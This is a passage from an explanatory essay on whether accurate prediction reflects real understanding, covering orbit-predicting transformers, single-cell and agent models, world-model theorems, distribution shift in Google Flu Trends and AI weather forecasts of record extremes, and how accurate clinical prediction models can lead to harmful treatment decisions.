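The orbit network may have failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space. It would have needed accurate distances to apply a law that depends on them.

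Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, adding some noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to handle small errors. They then tested which quantities they could read from the networks' internal activity. When a network received the last 100 positions, its activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, its activity encoded the forces better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (0.9).

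Simple arithmetic helps explain the difference. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

A network given only two of a planet's positions has too little information to fit an ellipse, so to predict the next position it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can fit a curve to them and continue it.

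The networks with longer histories also made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who picked the most accurate network would therefore have chosen one that used Kepler's method rather than Newton's. This is stronger evidence against relying on accuracy than the original failure, because these networks had no trouble with the coordinates.

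However, the Newtonian network had an easier problem than the one Vafa and colleagues set, because every star in the new simulation had the same mass. If the masses varied, two positions would not be enough to work out how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces will cope better with unfamiliar situations.

A neural network can learn the law of gravity from orbital data if part of the physics is built into it. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 graph neural network by Lemos and colleagues, which represents bodies as points and the interactions between them as links. Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's laws of motion, which state how a force changes a body's movement, so the network had to learn only what the force was. They then recovered the law of gravity from the network.

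### Genes and human choices

Simulated orbits make convenient tests because researchers know the true law. Biologists usually don't know the rules underlying their data, but they can run experiments. Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on records of which genes are active in single cells, about 33 million cells for scGPT. Biologists would like such networks to reveal gene regulation, the way some genes switch others on and off. But two genes may be active together because one controls the other or because a third controls both. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters can intervene by switching one gene off and seeing what changes.

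*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied the attention patterns of single-cell foundation models. These patterns determine how strongly a model links each gene to the others. They contained real biological structure but did not improve predictions of the effects of an intervention. Simple measures of individual genes predicted these effects with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.88, while links between genes, whether taken from attention or plain correlation, reached only 0.70. Disabling the parts of the network that seemed to represent gene regulation did not reduce its performance.

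*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) used a different method, which breaks a network's activity into separate features. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched known biology, but they scored only 6.2% on a measure of how specifically they reflected the effects of altering particular genes. The paper concludes that these networks need training on the results of interventions to learn gene regulation.

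Similar methods have had more success with proteins. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites networks trained on protein sequences that had learned features for known biological concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind. Accurate prediction can evidently produce a representation that scientists find meaningful, but it doesn't do so reliably.

A system may also predict human behaviour accurately without modelling how people make decisions. Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments, predicts new participants' choices better than classical theories of decision-making do. Serre and Pavlick report that it sometimes remains accurate even when researchers withhold the task description. It can do this by using patterns in the sequence of choices, but no participant could choose sensibly without knowing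 the task.

### Does learning to predict help an agent act?

An agent, a system that takes actions to reach a goal, seems likely to benefit from knowing what its actions will do. Developers have therefore begun to train agents to predict what they will observe next, and have reported that these agents complete more tasks. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prediction was the reason.

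Their main experiments used a language model with about 7 billion parameters and a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands such as "heat apple". One version was trained with a reward for predictions that resembled what happened next. A second was rewarded for predictions that resembled an observation from some other moment. For a third, a coin flip decided each reward. The researchers then gave every version 64 attempts at each household task.

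| Training | Correct predictions | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Training on mismatched observations made the agent much worse at prediction, but the agent kept nearly all of the improvement in its actions. Even training with random rewards produced most of that improvement. In these tests, the agent could choose from a list of permitted actions. When it had to come up with its own, the version trained on true observations succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with 15% for the version trained on mismatched observations and 14% for the one trained with random rewards.

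Che and colleagues found that training changed the agent's habits. Before training, 63% of its steps failed to carry out any action, and a quarter repeated an earlier cycle. After any of the three kinds of training, failed steps fell to 20% or less and repetition to about 3% or less. The trained agents also considered alternative actions more often. True observations still had some value of their own, since they gave the highest success rate on a single attempt when the list was available.

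This is good evidence that earlier studies gave too much credit to prediction, though it comes mostly from one small language model. Che and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Gupta and colleagues, who found that networks gained more from later training when their internal activity represented a Rubik's cube more accurately. Solving a cube requires keeping careful track of its state, whereas an agent in a simulated kitchen can make a lot of progress by issuing valid commands and not repeating itself.

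### When competence requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and therefore what would happen after an intervention.

An invented example shows how the proof works. An agent receives a penalty of 0.3 for carrying an umbrella and a penalty of 1 for being caught in the rain without one. A west wind brings rain with probability *p*, which an observer wants to find out by watching the agent. In a simulation, the observer sets the wind to west with probability *q* and otherwise prevents rain. The observer tells the agent *q*. The chance of rain is then *qp*, so the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever *qp* is above 0.3.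 If the agent starts carrying it when *q* reaches 0.6, *p* must be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt show that an observer who can make enough changes of this kind can reconstruct the entire causal model from the agent's decisions.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must do well after interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe, though it may be told what has changed. Its decisions must not affect the variables that determine the result, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstructed model is slightly inaccurate and may omit weak causal links.

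The theorem applies to prediction as well as action. To keep predicting pneumonia deaths accurately after being told of any change to the variables involved, such as a hospital no longer sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, a system would have to contain the causal relationships between asthma, treatment and death. The models of the 1990s did not contain them.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that can achieve many goals in one environment. A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals, having the door open at most *k* times in 100 presses or having it open more than *k* times. The agent's first action shows which goal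 it has chosen. A competent agent will choose the more likely goal, so if its choice changes when *k* is around 30, the door must open about 30% of the time.

If the agent handles goals of up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in the recovered probability *P* is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as about 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,000 steps. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore have more accurate models. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with a 1% probability, the error at 50 steps can be as large as 0.02, twice that probability, so an agent could have the same level of competence with a model in which the event never happens.

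Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent needs to learn only the parts of the environment that matter for its goals, and that its behaviour may reveal little about the rest.

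The theorem shows only that an observer could extract a model of the world from an agent's choices. The agent may not use that model to plan. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues extracted fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

### Success on one task and success on many

The theorems are consistent with the orbit experiment. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which pursues only immediate results can perform perfectly without containing any information about how its environment works. A world model becomes necessary only when the agent's goals are longer-term and more varied. The orbit network had a single task, and it did badly when Vafa and colleagues gave it another.

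The researchers also use "world model" in different senses, an ambiguity that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds throughout the field. Under the 2025 theorem's definition, a system has a world model if it accurately predicts the next state after each action, even if it represents nothing like mass or force. The orbit network nearly meets this definition, though it had no actions to choose. Vafa and colleagues instead looked for the quantities that explain the orbits. Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one, so an agent could satisfy their theorem without knowing which of two simultaneous events caused the other.

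Networks trained to predict can learn more than surface patterns. Richens and Everitt describe an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, who found a representation of the board inside a network trained to predict Othello moves. When they altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. Serre and Pavlick report similar evidence that language models represent grammatical categories and use them to choose words. But a network can use a representation of the board to find legal moves and still rely on something cruder when it learns a new task from 100 examples, which is what Vafa and colleagues measured.

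Someone deciding how far to trust a system should therefore look at the variety of its successes as well as its accuracy. Liang (2025) similarly argues in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that an economic model that predicts moderately well in many settings can be more useful than one that is highly accurate in a single setting. Success after deliberate interventions is especially informative, because a system that relies on correlations alone is likely to fail when an intervention breaks them. But the 2024 theorem requires success after changes to every relevant variable, and testers can only make the changes they think of.

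## What happens when conditions leave the range of the training data?

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases in a system's training or test data and the cases it meets in use. The damage depends on what has changed. Write *x* for the inputs and *y* for the outcome. The probability of any combination of the two splits in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*)

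The main kinds of shift are changes in the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), in the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(*y* given *x*), and in how often each outcome occurs overall, P(*y*). Any of them could affect a model that estimates the chance that a patient with a cough has flu.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs while their relation to the outcome stays the same. Suppose a university clinic adopts a model trained on elderly patients. The shift would not make the model's estimates worse if it had learned the right relation for every age. But the training data included few young patients, so the model's estimates for students are mostly extrapolated from elderly patients.

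*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. If a new virus causes the same cough and fever as flu, a patient who would have had a 60% chance of flu last year may have a 30% chance now. The patients may look the same as before, so checking the model's inputs would not reveal the change.

*Label shift* is a change in how often the outcome occurs, while the people who have it, and those who don't, look the same as before. Suppose 10% of coughing patients have flu in a quiet month and 40% at the winter peak. The odds of flu rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so each patient's odds should too. If a model trained in the quiet month gives a patient a 30% chance of flu, the correct figure at the peak is 72%. This is the easiest shift to repair, because anyone who knows the new frequency can correct all the estimates.

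Real shifts are often mixtures, and people who act on a forecast can cause one themselves.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating current flu levels in the United States from people's searches. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They compared 50 million common searches with official figures for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 searches that fitted best. On data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, and Google could produce them one to two weeks sooner.

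Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. After Google revised it, the system began to overestimate flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. A simple projection from official figures two weeks old would have been more accurate.

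Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting further searches, had led people to search for flu terms more often even when flu was no more common. That would be a concept shift. Combining the search data with the official figures still gave better estimates than either alone. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

### Record-breaking weather

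Weather allows a much larger test than Google Flu Trends, which was a single system with a few bad seasons. Forecasters can check their predictions every day at hundreds of thousands of places, and at least one of those places is usually setting a weather record.

Physics-based weather models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves and exchanges heat. AI weather models instead learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines old observations with a physics-based model. When a place breaks its heat record for a given month, the same physical equations still apply. But a neural network's training data contains no example of that place being so hot in that month, so one might expect its forecasts to be worse.

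Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this expectation on the world's land outside Antarctica, divided into 244,450 grid cells. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The weather in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

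Over all cases, all three AI models forecast wind more accurately than HRES, and all but Pangu-Weather forecast temperature more accurately. But on the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The gap was widest at lead times of a few days or less.

The AI models also forecast too few records. Their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The pattern was the same in 2018.

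### The forecaster's dilemma

Some of this pattern would appear even if the AI forecasts were as good as possible. Suppose the ideal forecast for a certain kind of day is a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the record is 40°C. The record then falls on about 16% of such days. The average temperature on those days is

38 + 2 × φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 41

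where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. A forecast of 38°C looks 3 degrees too low, although nobody with the same information could have given a better average. The comparison keeps the days that turned out hotter than expected and discards the others.

The apparent error also grows as the test concentrates on more extreme days:

| Days counted | Share of all such days | Average temperature | Apparent error of the 38°C forecast |
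|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0°C | 0 |
| Above 40°C | 16% | 41.1°C | −3.1 |
| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7°C | −4.7 |
| Above 44°C | 0.1% | 44.6°C | −6.6 |

The errors grow steadily even though the forecast has no cap. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove the general result and conclude that growing underprediction alone is not evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

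A forecaster who knew that only record days would be scored could add 3 degrees to every forecast. The mean squared error on days above 40°C would fall from 10.1 to 0.8, while over all days it would rise from 4 to 13. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. A deliberately exaggerated forecast had a mean squared error of 6.96 overall, against 0.67 for the perfect forecast, but it had the lower error on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

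The public usually judges forecasters this way after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists were cleared on appeal, but a forecaster who expects to be blamed like this has a strong reason to predict disaster every time.

Zhang and colleagues added checks that avoid the dilemma. In one, they counted only cases in which GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. In another, they counted both false alarms and misses, and HRES again did better.

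A second objection is that the AI models may forecast too few records because of how they were trained. Developers trained the models in that study to give a single value that minimizes the squared error. The best such forecast is the average of all the outcomes that might happen. On the days in the example, that average is always 38°C, so an ideal model would never forecast a record, even though 16% of those days set one. HRES instead simulates one possible future, which can go above 40°C.

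This objection explains the missing records better than it explains the size of the errors. On record days, an unbiased random draw from the possible futures would have a larger average squared error than the 38°C forecast, about 14 compared with 10. HRES must therefore have had some further advantage on those days, such as better information, a tendency to forecast temperatures that are too high, or being scored against a measure of the truth that favored it.

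### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A fairer test compares the probabilities that the systems assigned in advance to a record being broken. Weather services estimate such probabilities with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. If 5 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated probability is 10%. Newer AI systems also produce ensembles, and two groups tested them in October 2026 against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble.

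Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, used two Google DeepMind systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and every land cell for 2022. They set the record for each cell in advance and calculated a Brier score over all days, so false alarms counted too. They report a skill score:

skill = 1 − (system's score / physics-based ensemble's score)

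A skill of 24% means the Brier score was 24% lower (better) than the physics-based ensemble's. The researchers also counted how often the temperature on a record day was above every ensemble member's forecast, which means the system had given that outcome no chance.

| System | Brier skill on record heat, three days ahead | Records above every member, half a day to five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
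| Physics-based ensemble | 0 (baseline) | 39–45% |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles had slightly more members (56 and 64, against 50), but this difference is too small to explain the gap. Their probabilities were also better calibrated. Records occurred 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were within about 3% of the true frequency. In the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, even those made 12 hours ahead. At that lead time, the AI systems still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

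The statistical correction, which adjusts the physics-based ensemble's average and spread using its past errors, removed most of the complete misses. Much of the ensemble's trouble with record heat therefore came from its members being too close together, which is easy to fix. But the corrected version gave too much probability to records, and the AI ensembles still had clearly better Brier scores.

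Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also over land in 2022, on a coarser grid. They wanted a score for how far the record would fall as well as whether it would. Their starting point, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold: above 35°C, above 35.1°C and so on. They kept only the thresholds beyond the record:

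score = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*x* ≤ *z*})² d*z*, over all *z* above the record

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and the second term is 1 if the actual temperature *x* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. A forecaster can't improve this score by exaggerating, because the score includes every day and the threshold doesn't depend on what happened.

In forecasts two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat and 34–41% better on record cold. At ten days, their advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

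The results for wind were weaker. In two-day forecasts, three of the four systems did 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen, did 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of wind far beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat the ensemble on both record scores.

For heat, raising the threshold had the opposite effect. At two standard deviations beyond the record, with the standard deviation taken from each place's yearly extremes for that month, the AI advantage at two days grew to between 55% and 62%. This is weak evidence that AI extrapolates well, because only 28 cases of such heat occurred, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from days without such heat. The physics-based ensemble gave this extreme heat about eight times too much probability, so it was penalized for false alarms. On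 the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, though the forecaster's dilemma makes that figure hard to interpret.

An ensemble alone is also not enough. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made ensembles from single-forecast AI models by adding small random changes to the starting conditions. This narrowed but did not close the gap with the physics-based ensemble. The choice of model mattered more than how the changes were made, and the models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain.

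### Misses and false alarms

Zhang has since worked with other researchers on why the studies disagree. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went back to single forecasts and compared HRES with three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, on the records of 2022. They kept the forecasts and weather the same and changed only the score.

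When they counted only the days on which a record fell, HRES generally performed best, as in Zhang's earlier study. When they used a squared-error score that covers all days but concentrates on values beyond the record, HRES was clearly the worst at longer lead times. For a third method, they recalibrated every model before scoring it, so that the score measured only how much information the forecasts contained. Most differences were then small, with HRES ahead in some comparisons and Aurora or GraphCast in others.

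The counts explain the reversal. These figures, worked out from the rates that Biegert and colleagues report for all lead times together, show what happened for every 100 actual records:

| Type of record | Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| Heat | Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Cold | HRES | 51 | 49 | 43 |
| Cold | Aurora | 35 | 65 | 10 |
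| Wind | HRES | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| Wind | Aurora | 10 | 90 | 6 |

HRES caught about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. A test limited to record days leaves out those false alarms. The squared-error score instead penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

The right balance between missed records and false alarms depends on the user. HRES gave about 3.3 extra false alarms for each extra heat record it caught. A city that only has to open some cooled public buildings might accept that, but a factory that would have to stop production might not. A city that used Aurora could also issue a warning whenever the forecast came within a degree or two of the record, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms. The recalibrated comparison matters because, if the models contain similar information, much of the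 difference between them comes from their thresholds, which users can adjust themselves.

### Which weather data to believe

All these tests need a record of the actual weather, and the standard records disagree. ERA5 uses one version of the European Centre's model for the whole period, at a resolution of about 31 kilometres. The Centre's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts, uses a newer version at about 9 kilometres. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record-breaking heat for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

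The choice can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the heat records that ERA5 contains for 2020 and measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against each dataset in turn:

| Model | Typical error against ERA5 | Typical error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.3 degrees | 0.9 degrees |
| GraphCast | 1.4 degrees | 1.4 degrees |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.5 degrees | 1.4 degrees |
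| FuXi | 1.4 degrees | 1.5 degrees |

Each kind of model tends to do better against the data it comes from. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice and judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. This means the models were not forecasting exactly the same quantity, though the practice seems fair to both sides. The researchers repeated the test with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather judged against the operational analysis, and HRES again did better, which is less surprising given these figures.

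The favourable results for AI ensembles also depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main comparison. When they used ERA5 instead, the two AI systems lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time. Three of the four systems that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on ordinary heat records once they were checked against the operational analysis, though most regained an advantage on more extreme heat.

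Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI systems again did better than the physics-based ensemble, but by smaller margins. WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill of 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The measured temperature was above every member of the AI ensembles for 50% to 52% of station records, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. This is the best evidence that the AI advantage on record heat is real. However, every system still gave no chance to about half or more of the station records, partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell smooths out local peaks.

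Both October studies of ensembles cover only 2022, so a few large heatwaves could strongly influence the results. Wind remains the clearest exception to the AI systems' success. On the wind records of 2020, HRES had smaller errors than the three single-forecast AI models with every dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used. But among the cases where an AI model and HRES had both forecast a wind record, the AI model was closer to ERA5.

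### Hurricane intensity

Forecasters of tropical cyclones, such as hurricanes and typhoons, need to predict a storm's track and its intensity, meaning its strongest sustained wind. AI systems have been much better at predicting track. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of the storms, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the true positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. It also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But it underestimated peak winds in the earlier part of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis on average.

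Extrapolation explains only part of this weakness. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a network that reproduced its training data perfectly would still make these storms too weak. FGN was trained further on the operational analysis, which has stronger winds, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that the bias remained. Chanh Kieu, an atmospheric scientist, writes in The Conversation's *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* that direct measurements are sparse over the open ocean, where storms gain much of their strength. Kieu adds that training a model to minimise its error smooths out sudden changes. In September 2026, for example, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to Category 5, the highest category, in 24 hours. Chaos may also limit how far ahead anyone can forecast intensity.

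Developers have had some success improving AI forecasts of storm intensity with fairly simple methods. In 2025, the European Centre's AI model predicted intensity less accurately than a forecast based on past averages would have, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In August 2026, the Centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, though it does not yet apply to the AI ensembles. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues report in *AIFS-TC* (2026) that a correction of this kind makes the model competitive with the best operational forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead, even for storms that strengthen rapidly. *DaYu-TC* (2026) instead feeds global AI forecasts into a more detailed regional AI model, which reduced the error in maximum wind by 23% to 29% for three other global models on 16 Pacific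 storms from 2023.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model already does well without such help. The US National Hurricane Center's review of the 2025 season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*) covers an unusually hard year in the Atlantic, with three Category 5 hurricanes. DeepMind's model predicted intensity there better than any other model and about as well as the Center's official forecasts, while the European Centre's physics-based global model had little or no skill. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model was the best individual model for the first two days, but specialised physics-based hurricane models did better at longer range. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's model was again about as accurate as the official intensity forecasts up to early September 2026, and that a method combining several models and correcting their biases did better than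 both.

A model's type is therefore a poor guide to how well it will forecast extreme weather, and so is whether the weather breaks a local record. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a record in one place may resemble weather that a global model has learned from elsewhere. That may be why GraphCast forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, a case that Zhang and colleagues mention. When a storm is stronger than anything in the training data, the model may have no similar examples to draw on. UC Santa Cruz's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* reports that AI models often fail to forecast unprecedented events such as Category 5 hurricanes, and Zhang and colleagues note that one model improved substantially on cyclones once its training data included such storms.

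A forecasting system may fail or succeed in conditions beyond past data, so a weather service has to test each system on the variable it cares about, preferably against direct measurements, and choose a score that reflects how much misses and false alarms would harm the public. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel. The later results support that advice even where the AI systems score better, because the AI models in their study tended to err on the same events, so a second AI model trained on the same data may be a poor check on the first.

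## Can an accurate forecast lead to a harmful decision?

A city that opens cooled buildings because of a heat forecast doesn't change the temperature, but a hospital that uses a survival forecast to decide whom to treat changes who survives. The hospital's forecast is based on records of past patients, so it estimates what happens to similar patients under the care they usually get. To make that decision, however, the hospital needs to know what would happen to each patient with and without the treatment.

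### Seeing and doing

Let *X* stand for a patient's features, *T* for the treatment and *Y* for survival. A predictive model estimates P(*Y* | *X*), the share of patients with features *X* who survive. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(*Y* | do(*T*)) for the probability of survival if somebody sets the treatment, regardless of what the doctors would otherwise have chosen.

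In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) give an invented example in which the two kinds of probability lead to different conclusions about a drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. All of them survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive without it. The other patients all die if they take the drug, and 30% survive without it. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure, so most of those who take it are resistant.

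| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients who made that choice with their doctors | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone did the same | 25% | 40% |

A model trained on these records would correctly predict that patients who take the drug are more than twice as likely to survive. But if a health official therefore gave the drug to everyone, overall survival would fall from 44% to 25%.

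Bareinboim and colleagues know the right answer because they invented the mechanisms, but researchers usually have only the records. The *causal hierarchy theorem* describes how much we can learn from those records. It separates three levels of question: what we observe, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened in a past case if someone had acted differently. Information from one level almost never determines the answers at a higher level, meaning that if we drew a set of causal mechanisms at random, the probability of drawing one for which the lower level was enough would be zero. The result is stronger for the step from observing to acting, because there is always another set of mechanisms that would produce the same records but respond differently to some action.

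An example adapted from the same chapter shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all patients get a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. In one scenario, the treatment does nothing. In another, it would have cured every untreated patient who didn't recover, a quarter of the total, but makes no difference to anyone else. The records would be identical in both scenarios, yet treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first and raise it to 75% in the second.

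*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much observational records can leave out. In one family of systems with *n* variables, a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering every question about interventions takes a number of bits proportional to *n*². The paper gives this as one reason that training a system to predict observations does not necessarily teach it the effects of actions, at least in the worst case.

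Researchers get round the theorem with knowledge from outside the records. Suppose someone knows that doctors consider only blood pressure when they prescribe the drug. Among patients with the same blood pressure, it is then a matter of chance who takes it, so a researcher can compare these patients with one another and weight the results by the size of each group:

P(*Y* | do(*T*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *T*, *z*) × P(*z*), over each level of blood pressure *z*

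Of all the patients, 24% have high blood pressure, and everyone in this group who takes the drug survives. Among the other patients who take it, 1.6% survive. Averaging the two survival rates, weighted by the size of each group, gives 25%, which is correct. But if the doctors also considered how ill each patient looked when deciding who got the drug, this calculation could give a wrong answer, and the records might not reveal the error. A randomised trial avoids the problem because a coin flip decides who gets the drug.

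### A harmful model with a better score

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out what can happen when doctors act on P(*Y* | *X*) anyway. Their paper, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2025. An invented example illustrates the main result.

A hospital has two groups of patients of equal size. In the first, 70% survive with treatment and 50% without it. In the second, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. The hospital has always treated everyone, so a model trained on its records predicts survival of 70% and 40%, and both figures are right. The treatment is burdensome, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with a predicted survival above 50%.

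| | Everyone treated | Only the better prognosis treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the first group | 70% | 70% |
| Survival in the second group | 40% | 20% |
| Average survival | 55% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.205 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die, yet both of the model's scores improve. The AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, which makes survivors easier to tell from patients who die. The Brier score improves because deaths in the second group are now more predictable, which outweighs the model's new error of overstating that group's survival by 20 percentage points.

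If the hospital had treated only the second group instead, the average survival rate would again have been 45%, because treatment adds 20 percentage points to survival in either group. The AUC, however, would have been 0.55. The two policies would have led to the same number of deaths but very different AUCs.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and *harmful* to a group if that group has worse outcomes than under the old policy. They assume that the mix of patients stays the same, that the model uses one yes-or-no fact about the patient which the old policy ignored, and that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. Under the new policy, doctors treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold, so they treat one group and not the other.

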